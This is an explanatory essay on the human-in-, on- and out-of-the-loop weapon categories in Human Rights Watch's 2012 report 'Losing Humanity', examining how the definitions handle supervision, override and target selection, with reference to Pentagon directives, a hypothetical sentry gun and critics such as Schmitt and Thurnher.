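# The In-, On- and Out-of-the-Loop Weapon Categories in Human Rights Watch's 2012 Report "Losing Humanity"

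## What was "Losing Humanity" and what was it responding to?

"Losing Humanity: The Case against Killer Robots" is a 50-page report about weapons that could choose and attack targets without human intervention. Human Rights Watch, an international organisation that documents abuses and campaigns for changes in law, published it with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic on 19 November 2012. In the accompanying press release, Human Rights Watch said that such weapons did not yet exist and called for a treaty to prohibit their development, production and use before they appeared in national arsenals.

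Bonnie Docherty, the lead author, worked for both publishers, as a senior clinical instructor at the Harvard Law School clinic and a senior researcher at Human Rights Watch. Two students from the clinic worked on the report with her, and Steve Goose, director of Human Rights Watch's Arms Division, edited it. Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, reviewed the technical material. He had helped found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scientists and philosophers that already wanted limits on these weapons. Jody Williams, who shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize with the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, encouraged the project. The landmine treaty came after armies had laid millions of mines. Goose argued for acting earlier with robots, because governments would be harder to persuade once they had invested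 in the technology.

Autonomous weapons were not a new subject in 2012, but few human rights organisations had worked on them. In 2010 Philip Alston, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, complained that human rights and humanitarian bodies had left the growth of lethal robotics almost entirely unexamined. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) cites his remark on its first page. On the day the report was released, Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, listed earlier efforts on the blog Duck of Minerva. Some scholars had been asking for a ban since at least 2004. Sharkey's committee proposed a norm against autonomous weapons at a meeting in Berlin in 2010, and Jakob Kellenberger, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), made a statement about them in September 2011. In April 2012 the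 British group Article 36 became the first non-governmental organisation to suggest an outright ban. Human Rights Watch called its report the first major publication on the subject by a non-governmental organisation. Carpenter's chronology supports that claim for full-length reports, but shows that the call for a ban came earlier.

Carpenter expected the report to matter largely because Human Rights Watch was behind it. Her research on weapons campaigns had led her to think that whether Human Rights Watch and the ICRC were involved best explained why some causes became prominent and others did not. She also credited "Losing Humanity" with separating killer robots from drones, which earlier critics had tended to conflate. She had not yet read the report closely, so her post is better evidence of Human Rights Watch's standing than of the quality of the report's argument.

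### Remote control, and plans for less of it

The confusion with drones was understandable because the best-known armed robots of 2012 were the Predator and Reaper aircraft, which people flew remotely. The *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009) explained that operators controlled most of the service's unmanned aircraft from distant sites, beyond line of sight and largely over commercial satellite links. The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2011-2036* (2011) still described current systems as needing "a high degree of human interaction".

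The US Department of Defense wanted to reduce that dependence, and gave manpower, communications and speed as its reasons for pursuing more autonomy. Remote control takes many people and a constant high-speed connection. The Air Force put the annual cost of running 50 Predator and Reaper patrols over commercial satellites at about $25 million. An enemy can jam a link, and even a robust network sometimes fails. Human decisions also take time. The department's stated vision included "gradually reducing the degree of human control and decision making" in unmanned forces. The budget for unmanned systems was $6.6 billion in fiscal year 2011, with a planned rise to $7.9 billion by 2015. About 85 percent of the five-year total was for aircraft. These sums include remote-controlled systems, so they don't show how much went into autonomy.

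The planners often describe the human role in terms of a loop. A standard American list divides an attack into six steps: find a possible target, fix its position, track it, target it (decide whether and how to attack), engage it with force, and assess the result. A more general model, the "OODA loop", has four steps: observe, orient, decide and act. Both are called loops because the result of one action becomes the first observation of the next round. In the debate over robotic weapons, "the loop" means the sequence from finding a target to applying force against it, and "in", "on" and "out of" describe a person's position relative to that sequence.

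The US Air Force predicted that by 2047 technology would be able to run through the four steps in microseconds or nanoseconds, far too fast for a person to take part in each one. Its planners expected humans to be increasingly "on the loop", monitoring the execution of certain decisions, rather than "in the loop". Political and military leaders would first have to settle legal and ethical questions, including who would be responsible for mistakes, and operators would keep the ability to override an aircraft or change its level of autonomy instantly. The plan was still current when Human Rights Watch published its report. The Air Force replaced it fifteen months later with *RPA Vector* (2014).

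One fictional scene in the Pentagon's 2011 roadmap is set off the coast of West Africa in the 2030s. A hostile drone takes off to hunt for allied aircraft, and a commander launches the unmanned MQ-1000 aircraft in response. The rules of engagement allow the MQ-1000 to operate autonomously, and it shoots the drone down at once. The target is a machine, not a person, and the roadmap describes its scenes as glimpses of possible capabilities, not requirements. A panel of Pentagon advisers took a more cautious view in June 2012. The covering letter to the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in Department of Defense (DoD) Systems* (2012) said that the value of unmanned systems lay in extending and complementing what people can do, not in directly replacing them.

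These documents support the view that the United States was heading towards greater autonomy. They do not record a decision to let machines kill people on their own, and Human Rights Watch did not say that they did. Its release acknowledged that no major power had decided to deploy fully autonomous weapons. The complaint was narrower: military officials promised human oversight "for the immediate future", the oversight might not be effective, and their statements left full autonomy open for later. (The Pentagon published its own directive on autonomy in weapons two days after the report came out.)

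### What it means to select and to engage

Sari (2026) observes that most definitions of autonomous weapons are based on the capacity to select and engage targets without human intervention. Selecting a target means determining which particular object, person or group to attack, and engaging it means using force against it.

A drone crew that watches a truck on a screen, judges it to be a military target and fires a missile has selected the truck, even if the missile then steers itself onto it. If people instead supply only a general description, such as a type of radar signal or an object's speed and heading, and the weapon's sensors and software pick out the particular object that matches, the weapon selects the target. Someone has still switched the weapon on and put it in a certain place, which is why the definition that the ICRC (2026) uses begins with "once activated", but no person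 has decided on the individual target.

That omission matters more in some settings than in others. A weapon that fires at anything approaching a warship at missile speed will endanger few civilians. But the ICRC now sees armed forces loosening limits on where and against what they may use autonomous weapons, and has called for new binding rules.

### The rules that the authors applied

"Losing Humanity" judges these weapons mainly by international humanitarian law, the treaties and custom that govern how parties to an armed conflict may fight. This law binds every side, whoever started the war. The report's argument relies mostly on three of the law's rules.

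Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian property, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. Uniforms sometimes make this easy. In wars where fighters dress like everyone else, a soldier may have to judge from behaviour whether someone is about to attack. *Losing Humanity* gives the example of a soldier who must tell a frightened civilian from a threatening enemy.

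Proportionality applies once the target is lawful. It forbids an attack if the attacker expects incidental harm to civilians that would be excessive in relation to the military advantage anticipated. No formula converts lives into military advantage, so applying the rule requires judgment about a specific attack at a specific time. A reader who commented on Carpenter's post objected that Goose had misdescribed the law by speaking of "minimizing civilian deaths", since the law prohibits only excessive harm. The reader was right about proportionality but overlooked a separate duty to take feasible precautions to avoid, or at least minimise, civilian harm.

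Military necessity allows only the force a party needs to achieve a legitimate military purpose, and only where no other rule forbids it. Destroying a village because it might one day be useful to the enemy would not meet this standard.

"Losing Humanity" also invoked the Martens Clause, named after the Russian diplomat who proposed it at the 1899 Hague Peace Conference. Under the clause, people in situations that no treaty covers are still protected by custom, the principles of humanity and the "dictates of public conscience". Human Rights Watch read the clause as prohibiting weapons that offend public conscience, and concluded that fully autonomous weapons would "likely" contravene it. This is a strong reading, and lawyers disagree about whether the clause can outlaw a weapon by itself or only helps to interpret other rules.

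The last duty is procedural. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. (The campaign group Article 36 is named after it.) The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it reviews new weapons under its own policy. Human Rights Watch and the clinic wanted states to begin these reviews at the earliest stage of development and to include technology that could lead to fully autonomous weapons, even if nobody had armed it yet.

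### The argument and its order

The main claim of "Losing Humanity" is that robots with complete autonomy "would be incapable of meeting international humanitarian law standards", and that states should therefore ban them. Docherty and her colleagues first sort robotic weapons by the amount of human involvement, then survey military plans and the weapons they regard as precursors, including automatic systems that shoot down incoming munitions. Next they set out the protections that civilians have in war and test fully autonomous weapons against the legal rules. They then turn to protections outside the law, arguing that a robot would lack the compassion that sometimes stops a soldier from killing, and that leaders who risk fewer of their own troops would find it easier to go to war. On accountability, they argue that if a robot killed unlawfully, it would be hard and arguably unfair to blame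 the commander, the programmer or the manufacturer, and pointless to punish the robot. The full recommendations, to states and to roboticists, come at the end.

The legal argument depends on a prediction about technology. "Losing Humanity" considers two ways in which engineers might make a robot obey the law: algorithms that weigh up a combat situation numerically, and "strong" artificial intelligence that imitates human thought. It rejects both, arguing that the rules demand human judgment and an understanding of other people's intentions, "something a robot could not do". The commenter on Duck of Minerva singled out this sentence. He asked how much understanding of intentions the law requires, how much soldiers typically have, and how anyone could know that a robot would never have it. The report's summary does not answer those questions. He favoured a ban himself, but worried that a case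 based on what machines cannot do would draw the campaign into arguments about the limits of artificial intelligence.

That objection applies less to the points about accountability and easier wars, because neither depends on the robot performing badly. A machine that distinguished civilians from soldiers perfectly well could still make starting a war politically easier, and if it did make an unlawful attack, it would still be hard to decide whom to punish.

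According to the report, "some" military and robotics experts had predicted fully autonomous weapons within 20 to 30 years, or between 2032 and 2042. According to the press release, "many" experts predicted this and others expected the weapons sooner. The case for acting in 2012 did not depend on a precise date. Goose argued that a ban would be easier to win while governments still had little to give up.

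## How do the three categories divide weapons?

"Losing Humanity" sets out the three categories on page 2, in a short passage on definitions. Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic first describe a robot broadly, as a machine that can sense and act according to its programming. They say that every robot has some autonomy, meaning the ability to operate without human supervision, but that the amount varies greatly. They then sort robotic weapons, which they define as unmanned, by how much humans are involved in the weapons' actions.

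A human-in-the-loop weapon can select targets and deliver force "only with a human command". A human-on-the-loop weapon can do both "under the oversight of a human operator" who can override it. A human-out-of-the-loop weapon can do both "without any human input or interaction". The categories range from remote-controlled drones to machines with complete autonomy.

*Losing Humanity* says that robotic weapons "are often divided" this way but cites no source. The passage has footnotes on what a robot is, the importance of an override and other names for killer robots, but none on the categories. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013), a briefing paper that restates the scheme, says that "many other sources" used the in-the-loop label in the same way, but names none. The claim is believable, since US Air Force planners were already writing about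 people "in" and "on" the loop in 2009. Still, a reader who finds the definitions unclear has no fuller original to consult.

### Two questions and a sentry gun

An in-the-loop weapon can apply force only on a human command. A weapon that can apply force without a command is on the loop if someone oversees it and can override it, and out of the loop otherwise.

A weapon is on-the-loop only if a person is watching it and can stop it. It doesn't qualify if the person watching has no means of stopping it, or if it has a working stop button but no one is there to press it.

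A hypothetical machine gun on a tower beside a border fence shows how the questions work. It has a camera, a heat sensor and software that recognises people. An operator sits in a bunker some distance away, with a screen, a "fire" button and a "stop" button. The gun has three settings.

On the approval setting, the software detects a person and draws a box around them on the screen, and the gun fires only if the operator presses "fire". On the veto setting, the same box appears with a ten-second countdown, and the gun fires at zero unless the operator has pressed "stop". On the unattended setting, the screen is off, the buttons are disabled, and the gun fires at anyone the software detects in front of the fence.

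| Setting | If the operator does nothing | How the operator can prevent a shot | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | The gun does not fire | By withholding the command | Human-in-the-loop |
| Veto | The gun fires after ten seconds | By pressing "stop" in time | Human-on-the-loop |
| Unattended | The gun fires | No means of doing so | Human-out-of-the-loop |

The hardware is the same on every setting, and the software picks out the same people. An attentive operator might allow the same shots on the approval and veto settings. But if the operator falls asleep, looks away or can't decide, the gun shoots the person at the fence on the veto setting and not on the approval setting.

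The gun behaves the same way in the veto and unattended settings until someone presses "stop". Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, two lawyers at the US Naval War College who opposed a ban, made the same point about real weapons in *Out of the Loop* (2013). They argued that the "only substantive distinction" between supervised systems and fully autonomous ones is a human monitor with the power to override.

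### What must a person command?

Even the approval setting is hard to classify, because it is not obvious who selected the target. The software found the person and drew the box, and the operator only agreed. The phrase "select targets and deliver force only with a human command" could mean that the weapon needs a command for each step, or just one command before it shoots. Under the first reading, the gun on approval would fit no category. It would not be an in-the-loop weapon, because it picked out the person unprompted, or an on-the-loop weapon, because it can't fire by itself. The more sensible reading is therefore that a command to fire at a particular target is enough.

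Later paraphrases did not settle the matter. In the 2013 briefing paper, Human Rights Watch described a weapon that needs a command "in order to select targets and deliver force", as if the order came before the selection. Schmitt (2013), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, took the definition to mean that a human must "direct the system to select a target and attack it". Under a literal reading, a commander could meet that requirement with one order in the morning to find someone and shoot them, and the sentry gun would then count as in the loop on every setting.

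The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) is more precise here. Its nearest equivalent to an in-the-loop weapon is a "semi-autonomous weapon system", which is intended to engage only targets that a human operator has selected. The glossary defines target selection as the determination that a target "is to be engaged", so finding a possible target does not count as selecting it. The machine may detect, track, identify and prioritise possible targets and point them out to the operator. It may also choose when to fire, provided that a person decides which targets to engage. By this standard, the operator of the sentry gun selects the target by pressing "fire", although the software found it.

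The current version of the Department of Defense's directive, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), redefines target selection as the "identification" of a target for engagement. This probably doesn't change the category of the gun that needs human approval to fire. Although identification sounds more like something the software does, the directive still lists identifying potential targets among the functions a semi-autonomous weapon may perform.

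A weapon's category may also depend on how specific a person's choice of target has to be. Suppose an operator tells a gun to fire at anyone carrying a rifle. The operator has chosen a type of target, and the gun selects the individual. Human Rights Watch described the Pentagon's semi-autonomous weapons as engaging "specific targets or types of targets" that an operator selects, and Schmitt wrote of "categories of targets". Both treated these weapons as the counterpart of in-the-loop weapons, so on their account the gun might still count as in-the-loop.

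The text of the 2012 directive was narrower, referring to "specific target groups" without defining them. In 2023 the Department of Defense added a definition under which a particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group but a particular model of tank is not. By that rule, the order about rifles makes the gun an autonomous weapon. The narrower reading also suits "Losing Humanity" better. Even on the unattended setting, the gun uses a description of its targets that somebody wrote. If choosing a description counted as a command, almost every weapon would be in the loop.

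### Is the category a property of the machine?

An out-of-the-loop weapon is "capable of" acting without human input. If this phrase describes the machine, the sentry gun is always an out-of-the-loop weapon, because it can always be switched to fire unattended. If the phrase describes the machine's current setting, the gun changes category whenever someone turns the switch.

The wording of the out-of-the-loop definition supports classifying weapons by what they can do rather than how people use them. So does the proposed ban on development and production, which would have to apply to weapons that nobody had yet used. But under this reading, very few weapons would be on the loop. A gun that can fire without a command while an operator watches can usually still do so when nobody is watching. Only a weapon with a lock that disables it when unsupervised would be on the loop by design. Nothing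 on page 2 suggests that Docherty and her colleagues meant the category to be so narrow. The scheme treats "under the oversight of a human operator" and "capable of" as the same kind of criterion, although the first describes how people are using a weapon and the second describes what it could do.

Other writers have avoided the problem by referring to modes. The legal scholar Heller (2023), for example, writes of weapons "with a fully autonomous mode", which allows one machine to have several levels of autonomy. The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon by its capacity, as one that "can" select and engage targets by itself, but a semi-autonomous weapon by its purpose, as one that "is intended to" engage only what an operator has selected. Under the Pentagon's 2023 rules, certain autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, but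 systems intended only for semi-autonomous use are exempt. An army that planned to use the three-setting gun only on approval might therefore avoid the review, even though the gun still had its unattended setting.

A weapon can also change category without anyone touching the switch. Suppose the gun is on veto and the cable to the bunker breaks. If the countdown continues but the "stop" button no longer works, the gun has accidentally become an out-of-the-loop weapon. In 2012 the Department of Defense addressed a similar danger by requiring that, if a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform lost communications, it be unable to attack targets that no authorised operator had selected. The definitions in "Losing Humanity" contain no such condition, so they classify the gun correctly only while the cable works.

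### What does "without any human input" leave out?

People always make decisions before a weapon fires. Someone built the tower beside the fence, decided how much ground its gun should cover, wrote the software and switched it on. Schmitt objected that a fully autonomous system is "never completely human-free", because a designer or operator must at least program it. In their joint article, Schmitt and Thurnher added that an operator also has to decide to use it in a particular battlespace. Schmitt expected future weapons to attack only targets that met predetermined criteria, within an area that operators had set. He also quoted the Pentagon's science advisers, who had written that human operators supervise all autonomous systems "at some level".

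If programming and launching count as input, out-of-the-loop weapons cannot exist, and a ban on them would prohibit nothing. This objection is right about the wording but weaker against the idea behind it, because the definition only needs to say when input starts to count. The Pentagon's definition, like the one the ICRC now uses, does this with the words "once activated", and rules out only "further" intervention after that. "Losing Humanity" makes most sense if it also counts only input after activation, since the input that an in-the-loop weapon requires, and an out-of-the-loop weapon lacks, is a command about a target. Schmitt's own definition needed a similar allowance. He wrote that the crux of full autonomy is the ability to identify, target and attack "without human interface", and then explained that people would still have programmed the system.

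Starting from activation does have a drawback, which is that it ignores how long ago the activation took place. An operator who sees an armed attacker climbing the fence and switches the gun to unattended for five seconds has more or less chosen the target. An operator who leaves it on that setting for a year has not chosen anyone. Both have activated the weapon and then left it alone, and the scheme puts both in the same category. (Whether autonomy is better understood as a spectrum is a separate dispute.)

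### Three accounts of full autonomy

The most important term for the proposed ban is "fully autonomous weapon", which Human Rights Watch applies on page 2 to all out-of-the-loop weapons and to on-the-loop weapons whose supervision is so limited that they are effectively out of the loop. Other parts of "Losing Humanity" describe full autonomy differently. In the opening paragraph of the summary, fully autonomous weapons are those that could select and engage targets "without human intervention". The press release from Human Rights Watch (2012) has almost the same wording. In the chapter on accountability, however, such weapons are "by definition, free of human supervision".

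These descriptions classify the sentry gun on veto differently. Suppose a person approaches the fence, the countdown starts, and the operator watches it run to zero. The gun has then selected and engaged a target without human intervention. Because the summary refers to what weapons "could" do, it would still cover the gun if the operator had pressed "stop". Read literally, the summary's wording covers the whole on-the-loop category, since a weapon that could not fire unless its operator stepped in would be an in-the-loop weapon. This holds however long the countdown lasts and however closely the operator watches.

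Under the accountability chapter's wording, no on-the-loop weapon is fully autonomous, because a fully autonomous weapon must be free of human supervision. The gun whose operator has a veto is supervised, and so is a weapon whose operator has only half a second to react. By contrast, the summary's phrase covers all on-the-loop weapons, and the definition on page 2 covers some.

All three draw the line in roughly the same place if "intervention" means an effective chance to intervene and "supervision" means effective supervision. Human Rights Watch probably meant this. In 2013 it repeated the page 2 definition, but also wrote that it did not expect the supervised weapons that the Pentagon allowed for local defence to count as fully autonomous. It clearly did not want "without human intervention" to cover every weapon that an operator merely watches.

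The Pentagon used very similar language and did mean it literally. Its directive expressly included supervised, or on-the-loop, weapons among those that can attack "without further intervention". Within a week, Mark Gubrud (2012) observed in *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, written for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, that the definition gave on-the-loop weapons "the same status" as out-of-the-loop ones. He called this a conservative and good policy. The rules on use still treated the two categories differently, because the directive gave advance permission for lethal force only to supervised weapons, and only in local defence against targets other than people.

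Other specialists had trouble matching Human Rights Watch's terms to the Pentagon's. Schmitt wrote that the Pentagon called an out-of-the-loop weapon a "fully autonomous weapon system", but the directive's glossary has no such term, and its "autonomous weapon system" also includes on-the-loop weapons. In *Parsing the DoD's Directive on Autonomous Weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2012), Charli Carpenter took Human Rights Watch's categories to depend on who selects the target and the Pentagon's to depend on whether a human can intervene. She wrongly concluded that the Pentagon had imagined a level of autonomy beyond the out-of-the-loop weapon. The two levels are the same, because on page 2 of *Losing Humanity* an on-the-loop weapon already selects its own targets, and a weapon is out of the loop when no human overseer can override it.

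The inconsistency in "Losing Humanity" also affects its argument about who could be held responsible for an unlawful attack. Human Rights Watch does not list a supervising operator among the candidates, which is reasonable if fully autonomous weapons have no supervisor by definition. But the definition on page 2 includes some weapons that do have one, and for those Human Rights Watch would also have to explain why the operator could not be held responsible.

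## Why did the report count some supervised weapons as fully autonomous?

Human Rights Watch counts some on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous because "the supervision is so limited" (page 2). A similar thought is that it would be unfair to blame an operator for an attack they had no real chance to stop, though the report does not make this point about accountability. Page 2 gives no example of such a weapon. The examples are in the full recommendations on pages 46 and 47, and the reasoning is spread across those pages, the summary and a footnote.

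### The argument in steps

1. Fully autonomous weapons are dangerous because no person exercises judgment when the weapon applies force.
2. An override preserves that judgment only if the operator can understand what the weapon is about to do, decide whether to allow it, and act before it fires.
3. If the operator cannot do all of this, the weapon will make the same attacks that it would make with nobody there.
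4. Such a weapon is as dangerous as an out-of-the-loop weapon, so it belongs in the same class and under the same ban.

The first step relies on the main case against killer robots, so people can reject it if they think a machine could follow the law as well as a soldier. They might still want an override as a safety device, but they would have no reason to think that a weak override makes a weapon unacceptable.

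The second step is hard to dispute. When the sentry gun is on its veto setting, the operator can fail to stop a shot for several reasons. The screen might show a box but no clear picture of the person inside it, so the operator can't tell what is happening. The picture might be clear but the person's behaviour ambiguous, and ten seconds might be too short to decide. Or the operator might decide in time and press "stop", but a slow connection might deliver the signal after the shot.

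The third step is a little too strong. Suppose one operator watches fifty armed aircraft and cannot assess each attack in advance. After seeing one of them hit a bus, the operator could still recall the other forty-nine. This would come too late for the passengers, but it might save other people, whereas aircraft with nobody watching would carry on. A badly supervised weapon may therefore be as dangerous as an unsupervised one in any single attack and less dangerous over a whole mission. (The opposite is also possible, if commanders send a weapon into riskier places because they believe that someone is supervising it.)

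Human Rights Watch gives two examples on pages 46 and 47. In one, a computer decides to fire and the operator has too little time to override it. In the other, one operator oversees a swarm of dozens of unmanned aircraft and cannot supervise them all adequately. An operator watching only one weapon can still have too little time to intervene, as was already the case with missile defences in 2012. The operator of a swarm may have enough time for each decision but face too many at once.

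### The SWARMS case

A swarm is a group of robots that coordinate with each other, much as insects do, without a person steering each one. Human Rights Watch's example was SWARMS, a research project at the University of Pennsylvania. It also cited a flight test that it dated to August 2012. It reported that many experts doubted whether one person could control such a group effectively, and concluded that a swarm with so little supervision would be a "de facto out-of-the-loop weapon". The operator could still override the aircraft in principle, but in practice the aircraft would choose and attack targets on their own.

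The best support for this is the project description in *SWARMS Project*, an article in Defense Industry Daily, a news site about military contracts. The researchers expected large groups of small vehicles to work "with little or no direct human supervision most of the time". They thought it would be very difficult, perhaps impossible, to guarantee control over each vehicle in war. The article began by imagining swarms that attack enemy troops, aircraft and ships, but its only step-by-step example involves no shooting. A contractor on a separate $1.5 million US Navy project explained how, without human intervention, a ground sensor might detect something, an aircraft would fly over to photograph it, a ground vehicle would respond to the pictures, and the remaining aircraft would spread out to fill the gap.

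The flight test was much smaller than the example it was meant to support. Boeing (2012) announced it on 6 August, after flights in Oregon in June. Boeing and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, not the Pennsylvania researchers, flew two ScanEagle surveillance aircraft. An operator with limited flight training gave them tasks and received information from them, using a laptop and a military radio instead of a ground control station. Boeing presented the technology as a way for troops to get intelligence faster. The test showed that one person could direct two aircraft with simple equipment, but it did not examine what happens when one person has to supervise dozens of armed ones.

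Human Rights Watch relied for the experts' doubts on *Developing autonomous fighting machines*, a June 2011 article in the British trade magazine The Engineer. Three specialists discuss the control of robot groups in the article, but only Noel Sharkey clearly takes the position that Human Rights Watch attributed to many. Sharkey, who also reviewed the technical material in "Losing Humanity", said that armed forces were moving towards a swarm of robots with one person in executive control. He said the robots would have to make more of the decisions because "one person can't pay attention to more than one robot". He also expected very fast machines to send their operator snapshots, with "the occasional chance of veto".

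Hisham Awad, who led work on unmanned ground vehicles at the arms manufacturer BAE Systems, worried about information overload. The operator of a single vehicle can see exactly what the vehicle sees, but with several vehicles the designers must choose to display what the operator most needs for the next decision. Awad treated this as a difficult design problem and did not say it was insoluble.

Nick Jennings, a control systems specialist at the University of Southampton, was willing to accept an armed swarm if a person identified the target and ordered the attack, leaving the swarm to select which aircraft would fire. He compared this to an advanced guided missile. Jennings's swarm is a human-in-the-loop weapon under the definitions on page 2 because it attacks only on a human command.

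His example shows that the number of aircraft is a poor measure of how well one person can supervise them. Fifty aircraft that need one decision about a target every hour may be easier to manage than a single aircraft that finds a new target every few seconds. The argument in "Losing Humanity" works for a swarm whose aircraft choose their own targets faster than the operator can check them. Human Rights Watch had reason to fear that armies would build such a swarm, but neither SWARMS nor the Oregon test was an example.

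### Thurnher and the rubber stamp

In footnote 3, attached to the definition on page 2, Human Rights Watch cites an opponent as evidence for the importance of a meaningful human override. Writing in a US military journal, Thurnher (2012), in *No One at the Controls*, argued that the law would permit fully autonomous weapons in most circumstances and that the United States should commit itself fully to them. Human Rights Watch quotes him as saying that such robots should nonetheless have a human override, and that "this oversight" would not be effective if the operator were "merely a rubber stamp to approve an engagement".

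In the original, the two remarks are several sentences apart and concern different subjects. Thurnher first says that a commander should be able to shut the robots down or recall them immediately. He then separately recommends that commanders set triggers for when a robot must get guidance from a human before it attacks. One example is when the robot's estimate of harm to civilians exceeds a preset limit. The people who respond would need "a high degree of clarity" about the robot's situation. Thurnher then mentions the rubber stamp, which refers to a person who grants these requests without thinking.

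Thurnher's warning is therefore about permission rather than the override, and a robot that needs permission for an attack is an in-the-loop weapon for that attack. The footnote treats both remarks as if they concerned the override. This barely weakens the argument, because an operator who doesn't understand the situation contributes no judgment whether or not they press the button. Thurnher called the robots fully autonomous even with an override. He did not say that a weak override makes a supervised robot equivalent to an unsupervised one. He recommended these controls as a precaution, to protect commanders from violations of the law.

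Another part of Thurnher's article gives Human Rights Watch better support. He wanted autonomous robots largely because they could fight faster than people and keep attacking after an enemy had cut their communications. But the override he recommended, an order to shut down or return, works only if someone gives it in time and it reaches the robot. It would often fail in the battles where he thought the robots would be most useful.

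The following year, Thurnher and Schmitt described the three categories in *Out of the Loop* without mentioning that Human Rights Watch also counted badly supervised weapons as fully autonomous. They wrote that Human Rights Watch had not suggested banning weapons with lesser degrees of autonomy, among which they included supervised systems. That is true only of systems whose supervision works. They assumed that it does, writing that the human monitor of a supervised system "carefully monitors" its operation.

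### Does the argument also cover nominal approval?

If the sentry gun is on its approval setting and the operator presses "fire" within half a second every time a box appears, no one is judging whether to shoot. If weapons are dangerous because human judgment is absent, this gun is about as dangerous as one that fires by itself. On page 2, however, "Losing Humanity" extends the label "fully autonomous" only to badly supervised on-the-loop weapons, and this gun is in the loop.

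The wording on page 46 is broader. Human Rights Watch wants the ban to cover weapons with so little human involvement in targeting decisions that people are effectively out of the loop. This arguably includes a weapon whose operator approves every shot without looking. Neither of the examples that follow in the report involves approval, so Human Rights Watch may not have had this case in mind. Eighteen months later, Human Rights Watch (2014) described fully autonomous weapons as able to select and fire on targets "without meaningful human involvement", which could also cover nominal approval.

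There are reasons to treat a requirement for approval differently from an override. Too little time or too many weapons can defeat an override, but neither by itself defeats a requirement for approval, because the guns do not fire if the operator falls behind and leaves requests unanswered. Approval becomes nominal only when the operator starts to agree without judging, perhaps from habit or under pressure from superiors. An inspector could not find this by examining the gun, because it depends on the operator's conduct. Counting weapons with nominal approval as fully autonomous would also include remote-controlled drones with careless crews. This would blur the distinction between drones and killer robots, which Carpenter had praised the report for making.

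The narrow definition is therefore easier to apply, but it leaves out weapons that are objectionable by the same reasoning. The broad definition fits that reasoning better, but under it almost any armed robot could count as fully autonomous if its operators were negligent enough.

### How limited is too limited?

"Losing Humanity" sets no minimum time for an override and no maximum number of weapons per operator. It leaves the line between acceptable and unacceptable autonomy to "further study". Wherever that line is drawn, ordinary changes in staffing or the pace of fighting can move a weapon across it.

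Suppose three sentry guns on the veto setting now guard the fence, and an operator needs eight seconds to study a picture, decide and press "stop".

| Situation | Countdown | Simultaneous alerts | Operators | Alerts they can judge in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet night | 10 seconds | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Three people at the fence | 10 seconds | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Three people, extra staff | 10 seconds | 3 | 3 | 3 |
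| One person, faster countdown | 5 seconds | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The guns are the same in every case. On the quiet night, they are on-the-loop weapons with working supervision. With the faster countdown, the supervision is too limited to matter, at least for judging who is at the fence. The operator could still press "stop" every time without judging anything, but an army that wanted this would be unlikely to set the guns to fire unless vetoed. When three people arrive and only one operator is on duty, the operator can judge one of the three alerts. The phrase "so limited" doesn't specify whether that is enough, or whether to consider an average night or the worst minute of the year, when the operator's judgment may matter most.

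Sharkey's remark about one person and one robot would set a very strict threshold, by which the two ScanEagles in Oregon would be too many for one person. Human Rights Watch wrote of dozens of aircraft and did not adopt a limit of one.

More staff may also help less than the table suggests. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes a swarm of low-cost ground and air vehicles built for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Over five large field experiments, the people running the swarm settled into the roles of commander, operator, health engineer (who looked after the swarm's condition), field operations officer, and support personnel. The size of this team was clearly a choice. But the commander set objectives and did not directly command the vehicles, while the operator turned the plan into tactics for the swarm. An army could add many people in the other roles without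 giving anyone more time to consider a particular attack.

The Pentagon had no threshold of this kind either. Its 2012 directive required weapons that allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". The provisions that Schmitt and Thurnher quote from it call for training and for controls that operators can readily understand, but do not mention response times or numbers of weapons. The concept is still useful without a number. An operator with half a second to respond is plainly not supervising an attack in any useful sense, while one with half an hour, a clear view of the situation and a reliable link may well be. The cases in between are harder, and some critics doubt that anyone can draw a line there between supervised and unsupervised attacks.

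### A test of the weapon, or of how an army uses it?

The three definitions leave it unclear whether a category describes a machine or how it is currently being used. The supervision test describes use, because changing the staff alone can change the result. The Pentagon's science advisers made a related point when they advised against viewing autonomy as "an intrinsic property of an unmanned vehicle in isolation". They wanted designers to consider people and machines together. Human Rights Watch's argument about supervision does this, which is its main advantage over a definition that refers only to the machine. But the organization also wanted to ban development and production, and at that stage there may be no crew to assess.

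Schmitt and Thurnher thought that Human Rights Watch had confused two branches of the law. Some weapons, such as biological weapons, are unlawful in themselves, even against enemy troops. Others are lawful, but soldiers can use them unlawfully, for example by shooting a prisoner with a rifle. They gave the example of the SCUD missile, which Iraq fired at cities in the Gulf War of 1990-91. Those attacks were unlawful because the missile was too inaccurate to hit military targets there reliably, but firing it at troops in open desert could be lawful. They concluded that a weapon is unlawful in itself only if a force could never use it without excessive risk to civilians.

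The distinction between a weapon and how it is used was drawn in reply to the claim that robots could not tell soldiers from civilians, but it also applies to supervision. Giving one operator fifty aircraft is like aiming a SCUD at a city, because the same equipment might be acceptable under other conditions. The obvious remedy would be a rule about use that requires enough operators and enough time for each decision.

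States can still ban a weapon by treaty when existing law permits it. The landmine treaty, for example, prohibits antipersonnel mines even where no civilian would ever walk. But a ban on production must specify what manufacturers may not build. If it covered every weapon that an army could supervise badly, it would cover all on-the-loop weapons, including those the report leaves out on page 2. If it relied on how the buyer promised to staff the weapon, a government could comply at the time of purchase and reassign the operators later.

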